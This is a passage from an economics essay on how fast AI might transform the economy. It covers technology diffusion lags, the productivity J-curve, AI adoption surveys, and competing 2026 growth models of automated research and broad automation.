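Much of the long lag for solar power and electric vehicles was development time. Fink and colleagues count from the first silicon solar cell in 1954 and from a General Motors prototype in 1973, but for decades after that, solar panels were too expensive for most uses and batteries were too weak for most drivers. AI that found cheaper designs could have shortened the wait.

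A technology's arrival in a country is also only part of its diffusion. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) uses data on 25 major technologies to separate how late a country gets a technology from how intensively it then uses it. Using the same method, Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimate that countries catch up at an average rate of 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. They find convergence three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If these trends continue, AI should spread faster than electricity did, but the trends alone don't suggest that it will be heavily used within a few years.

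### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why official statistics may miss the early benefits of a technology like AI. Firms have to invest in work such as developing new procedures, training staff and reorganising data. National accounts count a new machine as investment but miss most of this less tangible work.

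Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the business around AI, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 work in production and make 120 units. Measured productivity jumps by a third, although the firm is only 20% more productive than when it started. The statistics therefore understate progress in the first year and overstate it in the second.

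The effect can be large. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted American data for the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software. By the end of 2017, the adjusted level of TFP was 15.9% above the official one.

Weak productivity figures during the early spread of AI are therefore poor evidence against the fast view. They aren't evidence for it either, because firms that put the same effort into a useless technology would show the same dip. A J-curve can be identified only once productivity rises. Until then, the best clue is whether the firms that reorganised first have pulled ahead of similar firms that didn't.

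### How far AI has spread

Much of the disagreement about current adoption comes from surveys that measure different things. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% in three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this raised productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that AI made the assisted hours about 25% more productive, so the overall gain was small mainly because people used AI for so few hours.

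They also object that a personal computer was expensive while a chatbot is free to try. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that social media and smartphones are better comparisons, and that a survey of adults leaves out the AI that companies run inside their own software. Both objections are reasonable, and they make the comparison with computers harder to use in support of either view. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares AI with a longer list of household technologies, from electricity to the internet, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history.

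The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. At first it asked only about using AI to produce goods and services, and the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The share nearly doubled when the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function. It then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026.

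The ratio of firms using AI to firms not using it was growing by about 45% a year, three times as fast as the equivalent ratio for electric motors. If that continued, half of firms would use AI in a little over three years and 90% in about nine years. However, the motor figures measure the share of work done by motors, whereas the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user even if only one employee used AI once.

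*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, far more than in the Census data, perhaps because the Census Bureau counts a tiny business as much as a large one. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of firms had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and firms expected on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Managers may estimate these effects poorly, but they decide how much to spend on AI, and few of them were planning for a transformation.

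In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. The J-curve would predict this lag between adoption and profit, but the same pattern would appear if AI were failing to deliver the expected gains.

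User numbers are easy to misread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart shows Instagram, Netflix and others taking far longer. Narayanan and Kapoor call the comparison misleading, because social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. Its growth then picked up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

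The AI Futures Project prefers to look at how much people pay for AI, which is growing historically fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users, since few firms keep paying for a tool they don't use. But even $100 billion in annual revenue would be less than 0.1% of world output. AI would still be a small part of the economy even if it were worth many times what people pay for it.

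### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Defenders of the fast view have several reasons to think that AI won't follow the historical pattern. The simplest is that AI arrives over existing networks. Factories had to wait for power stations, and families had to save up for a computer, but a new AI model reaches every connected device on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and think it has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They say it feels dramatically faster because people now have to decide at once whether to use each new capability. Existing networks remove the wait for access, which was a large part of the wait for electricity, but they don't shorten the time that reorganisation takes.

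AI might shorten that wait too, by helping to install itself. It can write the code that connects it to a firm's old software and train the staff. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure jobs around them. The AI Futures Project similarly compares using AI to consulting a paralegal or a junior employee, which needs no new building and little training.

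Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to bring in an AI system: 10 to connect data and software, 6 for contracts and legal review, and 8 to change people's jobs. If AI does the technical part ten times as fast, the total falls only to 15 months. The other 14 months are harder to shorten because they involve negotiation and decisions that somebody has to answer for.

There is little evidence yet that AI can be put to use without people to install it. In 2025, OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that recommend how much pesticide to apply. OpenAI had some of the best AI in the world, so if it needed people for this work, AI could not yet do it alone. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so evidence that the newest systems still need such help would be stronger.

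Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that recursive technology does not bring recursive adoption, meaning that AI may speed up its own improvement without speeding up the institutions that have to use it. Offsetting Behaviour's blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes this argument, and its title refers to a possible way around slow adoption, which the economist Joseph Schumpeter described: new firms destroy old ones by doing things better. An old insurer might need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new one could start with AI handling most of the work.

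Displacing established firms also takes time, though. A new firm with 0.1% of a market that doubles its share every year needs nine years to reach half. If many such firms enter at once and start with 1% between them, the same growth rate gets them there in less than six years. Software firms sometimes grow this fast, but a new hospital or steelmaker needs buildings and permits as well as customers. *Lab vs. Life* cites Uber, which disregarded taxi laws and grew quickly. A start-up can rarely do the same in banking or medicine, where it needs a licence before it can trade.

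The AI Futures Project's main argument is that rivalry will speed adoption. A general who expects a rival army to use AI, for example, has a strong reason not to wait for decades of experience with it. The project expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, and it names AI companies, governments and the military as the ones that matter. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and in one survey 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

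This argument is convincing about power but weaker about economic output. An army or a ministry can adopt AI quickly and change the course of history without making the economy much more productive. Rivals' gains from AI can also cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happens in legal services, where AI lets both sides in a dispute produce more documents and neither gains. And some of the slowest users, such as a country's air traffic control, have no competitors.

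The AI Futures Project concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories. It expects very capable AI to overcome them, partly by persuading officials to cut bureaucracy. An AI that could do that would weaken most of the slow view's argument, but this again assumes the much stronger systems that the two sides disagree about. oliviahelens, who thinks AI will eventually break with all earlier technology, still judges Narayanan and Kapoor closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

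### Chatbots and the technologies AI might invent

Even if chatbots spread at record speed, the products that AI helps to invent may not. The claim that AI would quickly transform the economy depends on a flow of discoveries in energy, materials, medicine and manufacturing, and most of those would reach people as physical things. A chatbot is free to try and easy to give up, and it runs on a device its user already owns. To use a new process for making cement, a company has to build or rebuild a plant that it will then run for decades.

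Fink and colleagues estimate lags that differ in the same way. Even if unfinished development explains half the wait for electric vehicles, the other half was about three times as long as the whole wait for the internet.

New technologies spread slowly partly because people keep using old equipment. If cars last 15 years and every car sold from tomorrow had a new type of battery, only a third of cars would have one after five years. New technologies can spread faster where there is nothing to replace. By Fink and colleagues' measure, developing economies use fixed telephones only about 28% as intensively as advanced economies, but their mobile networks now reach a similar share of people because these countries didn't have to build landlines first.

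An invention can also be good enough to make owners scrap equipment that still works. This pays when buying and running the new machine costs less than just running the old one. Suppose an old furnace costs $100,000 a year to run, and a new one would cost $120,000 a year, with $40,000 for running it and $80,000 for buying it. The owner will keep the old furnace until it wears out. If AI-designed factories cut the purchase cost to $50,000 a year, the total falls to $90,000, and the owner should replace the old furnace now. How fast physical inventions spread therefore depends on how cheaply firms can build them, and a slightly better furnace will spread only as fast as the old ones wear out.

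## What growth models predict when research is automated

Premise 5 requires the technologies to transform output, as well as to be adopted quickly. Economists use growth models to estimate how large the effect on output could be, and two models from 2026 produce very different results. In one, output becomes infinite within six years. In the other, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth continued at its usual rate, even though machines gradually take over both research and production.

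### Weak links

Suppose a restaurant depends on two equally important tasks, cooking and serving, and its cooks become infinitely fast. How many more meals the restaurant can serve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. If σ is 0, the tasks go together in fixed proportions and faster cooking adds nothing. If σ is 1 or more, infinitely fast cooking gives infinite output. If σ is between 0 and 1, faster cooking raises output only up to a limit.

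Growth models usually combine tasks with this formula:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and the weights α add up to 1. Suppose σ is 0.5 and there is one unit of every task, so output is also 1. The exponents are then −1, which makes the formula the harmonic mean from Benjamin Jones's model of research. As before, unlimited productivity at one of two equally weighted tasks only doubles output. A task in unlimited supply drops out of the sum, so if nine tenths of tasks become unlimited, output rises tenfold, to 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.

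Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general rule. (This is Charles Jones, whose law of motion for ideas appeared earlier.) If productivity becomes unlimited at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
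| One third (half of all labour) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate for an AI that does all cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of that pays for cognitive tasks. With their preferred σ of 0.3, an AI that was infinitely productive at those tasks would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

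However, this calculation treats the displaced office workers as idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%. In the restaurant, output would quadruple instead of doubling, because the cooks could help serve. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the smaller figure may be more accurate at first and the larger one later.

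Jones and Tonetti have no direct estimate of σ for tasks, so they start from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A review of that literature gives a mean of 0.3, while two recent papers give 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Those estimates include what firms gain by handing whole tasks to machines. Substitution between tasks should therefore be harder, so the estimates are an upper limit on σ.

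Data on computers give some support for a low σ. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace everything else, firms would spend a growing share of their money on it. But all this evidence comes from decades in which the mix of people and machines changed gradually, so it is an unreliable guide to what would happen if some tasks could be done in practically unlimited amounts.

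### A model in which output explodes

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would speed up software research. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, which would normally slow growth unless the number of researchers kept rising.

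Automation adds two feedback loops that can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, better technology in one sector improves automated research in the same sector and in others. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

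The two loops together can keep technology improving even if neither could do so alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in technology leads, through automated research, to a further improvement of 0.8%. The next rounds bring 0.64%, 0.51% and so on, and all the rounds, including the first 1%, add up to 5%. Now suppose the extra output from each 1% improvement also pays for research that adds another 0.3%. Each round is then 1.1 times as large as the one before, so the improvements keep growing.

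Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means that growth would far exceed anything in history until something outside the model stopped it. The six years start from full automation of software research, which AI companies haven't reached.

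This result is striking because people would still be doing nearly all the research on engines, crops and medicines when the acceleration began, with only 5% automated. The obvious objection is that weak links, the tasks machines can't yet do, would hold back progress. Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough, so the forecast depends on how quickly automation would spread beyond the first 5%.

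### A model in which output accelerates slowly

Jones and Tonetti use history to study how automation affects the economy. In their model, each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Machines improve at their tasks much faster than people do, so the main benefit of automating a task comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving.

To measure how fast automation has progressed, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They then infer from official statistics that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950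 while the existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

The paper calls the use of ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation "heroic". If the true pace was half that estimate, machines' 3.6-point advantage could be as small as 0.1 points. Nobody has checked the task lists against an independent count.

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines. Better machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and therefore the research budget. They run the model under two scenarios, one in which AI continues the pattern of past automation and another in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

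| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must stay human |

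These figures come from a March 2026 draft and are still changing. A January draft put output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Charles Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), raised the 13% gain to 15%. The slides also show faster growth in the computer scenario. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to the model, puts that growth at 13% a year by 2040.

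The computer scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate. Its dates therefore don't work as a forecast, but it can still show how an economy might behave if such a break with the past began later.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks, such as comforting a confused dementia patient. In one scenario machines eventually do everything, in another people keep 3% of tasks forever, and in a third the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the very long run, growth explodes if machines do everything and falls to about 0.5% a year if some tasks stay human. But if AI continues the past pattern, the three scenarios are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

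Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give one reason to think that machines will eventually take over the last tasks that people do. In their model, machines learn from data, and the economy approaches full automation even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, as long as the returns to extra data don't diminish too quickly. This result concerns the long run and doesn't establish whether getting close to full automation would take ten years or two hundred.

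### How investment feeds the acceleration

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of their whole loop in one number, Φ, which is the percentage by which a 1% increase in the research budget eventually raises output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth if Φ is below 1.

Φ is 0.95 if AI continues the past pattern and 2.06 if all machines improve like computers. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, growth per person eventually settles at 19% a year. That is an odd prediction for a model that has become a standard argument that AI will transform the economy slowly, although the economy approaches this rate so gradually that people alive today would see little of it.

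Most of that 19% depends on investment. Higher output lets firms buy more machines, which raise output again and make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. If capital per worker couldn't grow, the model would give a Φ of about 0.6 and long-run growth of about 1.5% a year.

Investment raises growth much more once machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output and that 5% of capital wears out each year. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, investment adds 8% to the stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 3% a year. In an economy that needs workers, there are soon too few people to work with the extra machines, but in a fully automated one, output grows as fast as the stock of machines. If machines then become twice as productive, the same 20% adds 16% to the stock and growth rises to 11%. Another doubling raises growth to 27%.

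This loop requires the owners of the machines to keep investing, and land, energy and raw materials to expand along with the machines. The simple version of the model includes only labour and capital, so it can't show when the other inputs would run short.

The value of Φ is too uncertain to settle whether growth would eventually explode. It was above 1 in the January draft and is just below 1 in the March draft. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, Φ exceeds 1 if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, and their historical estimate is 1.7%. An error in ChatGPT's answers far too small to rule out would be enough to change the model's result from no explosion to an explosion. The forecast for the next few decades is more stable, because a loop barely strong enough to make growth explode would take a very long time to do so.

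### The pace of automation matters more than the elasticity

Economists' belief in weak links can't be the whole explanation for their disagreement with AI optimists, although *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) largely attributes the disagreement to it. Jones and Tonetti assume the same degree of weak links (σ = 0.3) in both of their scenarios, and changing how fast machines improve is enough to turn a 13% gain by 2060 into infinite income.

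In the model, as machines take over tasks, workers move into the remaining ones, which raises output in the tasks that most limit production. If machines take over x per cent of the remaining human tasks each year and capital's share of income stays steady, this raises output per worker by x/(1−σ) per cent a year.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth if σ = 0.2 | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
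|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (past average) | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4% | 5% | 5.7% | 8% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 29% | 40% |

Moving σ across this whole range changes growth by a factor of 1.6, while moving the pace of automation from the top row to the bottom changes it by a factor of 12. When σ is low, improving machines at tasks they already do is much less useful, but growth can still be fast if machines keep taking over new tasks.

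Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The post predicts that robots will match a typical person at general work by about the end of this decade, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% requires machines to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks each year, twelve times the historical pace. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people did 19% of tasks in 2023. They would still do 14% in 2040 at the historical pace, but only about 0.5% at the faster one.

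The post gives two reasons for expecting such a break. First, Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Second, the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been rising quickly. The post predicts that this trend will extend to physical work, because robot software now learns well and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. The criticism of the data is fair. The claim about robots is much less secure, since METR's trend comes mainly from software tasks, and even if a robot could rewire a house in 2030, there might not be enough robots to rewire millions of houses.

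σ still matters when people are no longer the bottleneck. Bayesian Investor expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030. If output needs energy and σ is low, scarce energy holds back a robot economy for the same reason that scarce labour holds back today's economy. But robots could build power stations faster than people can raise and train more people.

### Each model under the other's assumptions

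Putting Jones and Tonetti's σ into the scenario of Davidson and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect. With σ at 0.3, unlimited productivity at 5% of research tasks makes research in the other sectors about 2% faster, or 8% if the researchers move to the remaining tasks. Unlimited software raises GDP by less than 1%. So if the automated share outside software stayed at 5%, software could improve without limit while the rest of the economy barely changed. Output could explode only if tasks are easier to substitute than Jones and Tonetti believe, or if machines go on to take over the other 95%.

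Going the other way is harder, because Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate software sector that could grow faster than the rest of the economy. But they do offer an approximation: if growth starts at a rate g, output becomes infinite after about 1/((Φ−1)×g) years. Φ would have to be about 9.3, more than four times its value in the computer scenario, for an economy that starts at 2% growth to get there in six years. Even that is optimistic, because the approximation gives 23 years for the computer scenario, while the full simulation takes nearly 40.

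If AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, the same approximation gives an explosion in six years with a Φ of only 1.15. Much of the gap between the forecasts therefore comes from their different starting growth rates. A technology that triples every year can explode within a decade if its feedback loop is only slightly self-reinforcing, while an economy that grows by 2% a year would need an extraordinarily strong loop unless the technology speeds up its growth.

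The models don't seem to differ much in how productive research is. Jones and Tonetti's numbers for past automation imply an r of about 1.4 for machines, within the range of central estimates for AI software. The models do differ in how progress adds to research input. Better software directly provides more researchers in the AI research loop, while better machines in Jones and Tonetti's model have to raise output across an economy full of weak links before the research budget can grow.

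Jones and Tonetti's choice may be wrong for AI research but right for most other research, such as work on batteries, which needs materials, laboratories and staff whose supply grows with the economy. A model with both kinds of research, weak links calibrated to history, and automation that responds to AI progress would be a better test than either set of results alone.

Both results also depend on the list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti keep it fixed and treat a new technology as a better way to do something people have always done, so a tractor is a new way to till the soil. In their model, adding an essential new task can lower output, because that task might be a weak link. But people also buy things that nobody made before, and they could spend more on whatever AI makes cheap and good. Jones and Tonetti say they tried a version in which firms invent new goods and got many of the same predictions.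 They haven't published that version, which would be valuable because the fast view depends partly on products that don't exist yet.

### Delays between an idea and its use

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply. The model includes no delay for old equipment to wear out or for firms to reorganise their work or apply for licences. Similarly, in standard models like those Davidson and colleagues use, a new idea raises productivity as soon as someone finds it.

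Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to take into account how many producers had actually automated each task, so the figure of 1.7% a year reflects the speed of adoption as well as invention. The scenario based on past automation therefore already includes something like the usual delay in adoption. But if research suddenly became ten times as productive, adoption in the model would speed up to match, and nothing in the model represents the contracts, trials and construction that might slow it down.

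Adding an explicit delay would change the six-year result most. If every idea outside software took ten years to reach widespread use, output in those sectors during the first six years would depend entirely on ideas found before the acceleration began. New software could spread sooner and might raise output on its own, but that gain would be small if weak links strongly limit total output. For total output to reach a singularity within six years, therefore, feedback loops must be strong and most of the important delays must be much shorter than they have been.

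Such delays would also weaken the economic loop, because money for further research and machines would arrive late each round, and the lost time would add up. Investors could fill some of the gap by lending against future profits, as they already do for AI companies.

A longer delay would make little difference to the slow scenario's conclusion, because pushing the gains back by ten years would only shrink the already small gain expected in 2060. Critics of that scenario should focus on the pace of automation. There is good reason to question the six-year result over both delays and weak links.

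### Other growth models

Much of this work builds on a 2017 paper by Aghion and colleagues. Its model holds constant how productive people and machines are at each task, and assumes a path for automation. In that model, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti extend it by letting machines improve and by making the pace of automation depend on research. They also try to quantify the bottlenecks that the earlier paper only described.

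Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed models of growth under advanced AI in 2020. Jones and Tonetti list their survey among works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth when AI automates the production of goods and ideas. Korinek later co-wrote the paper with Davidson. The survey is most useful for showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and it doesn't forecast when explosive growth would occur.

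Epoch AI's GATE model can also produce explosive growth. It links spending on computing hardware to the share of tasks that AI can do, and assumes that some of the resulting output is reinvested in more hardware. Epoch AI published it as a scenario explorer, in which users can change the assumptions and see how the forecast moves, so a GATE forecast of explosive growth is not independent evidence that such growth is likely. As with Davidson and colleagues' result, a user who doubts the forecast has to ask whether AI would take over tasks as quickly as the chosen settings imply.

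Acemoglu's low estimate is calculated differently. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he combines evidence on which tasks AI affects with estimates of the cost savings. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75%. The method works well for small changes over a few years, but it leaves out AI's effect on science. It also has no loop in which higher output pays for more research, so it can't produce an acceleration, whatever the inputs.

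Even within this approach, the results depend heavily on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year instead of less than 0.1. Over a decade, that would raise productivity by about 7% from cost savings alone, which is more than in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. That scenario starts from the economy's usual trend and counts AI as part of the automation that has always sustained it, so a firm that replaces its call centre with a chatbot adds to growth above trend only if automation is moving faster than before.

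In the paper version of his talk, Charles Jones argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, while electricity, engines, computers and the internet came into use. In his slides, Jones suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same for a while longer.

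He treats this as the pessimistic case and thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also points out that weak links can make harm arrive sooner than benefits, because an economy needs nearly all its links to work before it can grow much faster, while someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one.

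## Whether research is the main route from AI to economic growth

AI could raise economic output both by producing new ideas and by using existing methods to do ordinary work, such as processing insurance claims or driving lorries. People who argue that recursive automated research would quickly transform the economy assume that new ideas would be the main route. Those who expect slower change often accept this assumption and dispute only how fast ideas become useful.

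In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that an AI able to do research would add more to economic growth by doing everyone else's jobs, and that AI would probably take over many of those jobs before it automates research. They grant that an AI used only for research would probably still add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

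### How much past growth came from research

Erdil and Barnett rely on growth accounting, which divides the growth of labour productivity (output per hour worked) among its sources. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Around half of that came from capital deepening, while total factor productivity (TFP) growth supplied about 0.8 percentage points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 of those points to research that private firms paid for. Public research gets about a quarter of research funding, but its results spread more widely, and the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens credit it with a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points.

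| Source of US labour productivity growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Capital deepening | about 0.95 |
| Private research | 0.2 |
| Public research | 0.2 |
| Other TFP growth, such as better management and learning on the job | 0.4 |
| Remainder, mainly workers' education and experience | about 0.15 |
| Total | 1.9 |

Research therefore supplied about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or 21%. Capital deepening has contributed about five times as much to growth as private research, roughly in proportion to spending. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research.

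However, these accounts separate capital deepening from ideas, although firms bought much of the equipment because someone had invented it. In standard growth models, capital deepening stops if TFP stops growing, because each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. If output has an elasticity of 0.6 to labour, as Erdil and Barnett assume, and 0.4 to capital, each point of TFP growth eventually supports 1.67 points of labour productivity growth (1 ÷ 0.6). Research then accounts for about 0.67 of the 1.9 points, or 35%.

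The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also doubt that capital by itself explains much of economic growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they point out that the capital stock has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, but capital earns only about a quarter of all income. On that basis, most of the growth in incomes came from greater efficiency.

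So research has probably mattered more than the 21% suggests. But past growth took place in economies that would have run short of workers if they had kept adding machines, while Erdil and Barnett are forecasting an economy in which machines do the workers' jobs.

### Where an extra AI worker would add most

Erdil and Barnett say that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They put the elasticity of output to labour at 0.6, about five times its elasticity to research, which implies about 0.12 for research. With those numbers, ten times as much labour would raise output fourfold, and ten times as much research would raise it by about a third. If labour and equipment both increased tenfold, output would also rise tenfold.

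*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains how AI workers could make economic growth about ten times as fast. With today's methods, doubling the number of workers and machines can roughly double output. People in a larger economy also learn more from experience and can afford more research, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Today's economies can't take full advantage of it because nobody can manufacture more people, but firms could manufacture the hardware that runs AI workers. Research contributes to this growth but isn't its main source.

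A company captures only part of the value of its research, because rivals copy its products and later inventors build on its results. Spending and growth accounts may therefore understate that value. Erdil and Barnett respond that even if research caused all TFP growth, as Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors assume, the elasticity of output with respect to research would be only about 0.3, half that of labour. They also doubt the assumption, because TFP differs between countries and periods for many reasons besides research.

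But an elasticity compares equal percentage increases, and a given number of AI workers would be a much larger percentage of a small field. Suppose a company has enough AI workers to add 1% to the whole labour force. In ordinary jobs, they would raise output by 0.6%. In research, they would add 20% to the research workforce, which would eventually raise output by about 2.2%, even at the low elasticity of 0.12. While AI workers are scarce, society would gain more from putting them into research.

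The answer changes when AI workers are plentiful. If they outnumbered people ten to one, they would raise output 4.2-fold in ordinary jobs but only 1.9-fold in research. At Bloom's elasticity of 0.3, research would raise output 4.9-fold, so the two uses would be close. These calculations apply the elasticities far outside the range of the data and assume enough laboratories for all the extra researchers, so they probably overstate the gain from research.

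Most of the benefit from a company's research goes to other people, so an AI company would still have a reason to sell the labor of its scarce AI workers for ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett's prediction about where companies will deploy AI is therefore better supported than their claim about where AI would do the most good.

Critics also complain that output is the wrong measure. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to GDP. In an online discussion of the article, one of its two authors replied that the claim is only that automating research alone would raise output by less than automating other labour alone. He added that technological progress depends on much more than researchers, since someone has to build the infrastructure for experiments and distribute the results. That is a fair point, so broad automation could bring a cancer cure sooner too. But his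 reply doesn't settle whether research is the most important use of AI for human welfare.

### Which jobs AI could take over first

Research seems to involve much more than abstract reasoning, though people often think of it that way and so expect AI to automate science early. Erdil and Barnett reviewed a US government list of what medical scientists do. They judged that reasoning alone was enough for 6 of the 14 tasks, including writing articles and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. When Erdil and Barnett used GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, the results also included a lot of physical work and complicated computer use.

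Some argue that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most routine jobs, so AI would spread through offices, shops and other workplaces before it could transform science.

The test is rough because it depends on the judgement of two authors and a language model. It also combines two obstacles that have weakened at different speeds. AI agents have become much better at long computer tasks since early 2025, but they still can't prepare a tissue sample without suitable robots, so the conclusion holds up better for laboratory science than for research on a computer.

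AI research is the most important exception. Critics of Erdil and Barnett give several reasons to expect its early automation:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the AI is expensive to run.
- Few regulations require a person to do the work.
- AI companies understand the job and have their own records of it for training.
- A few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to avoid mistakes every time.

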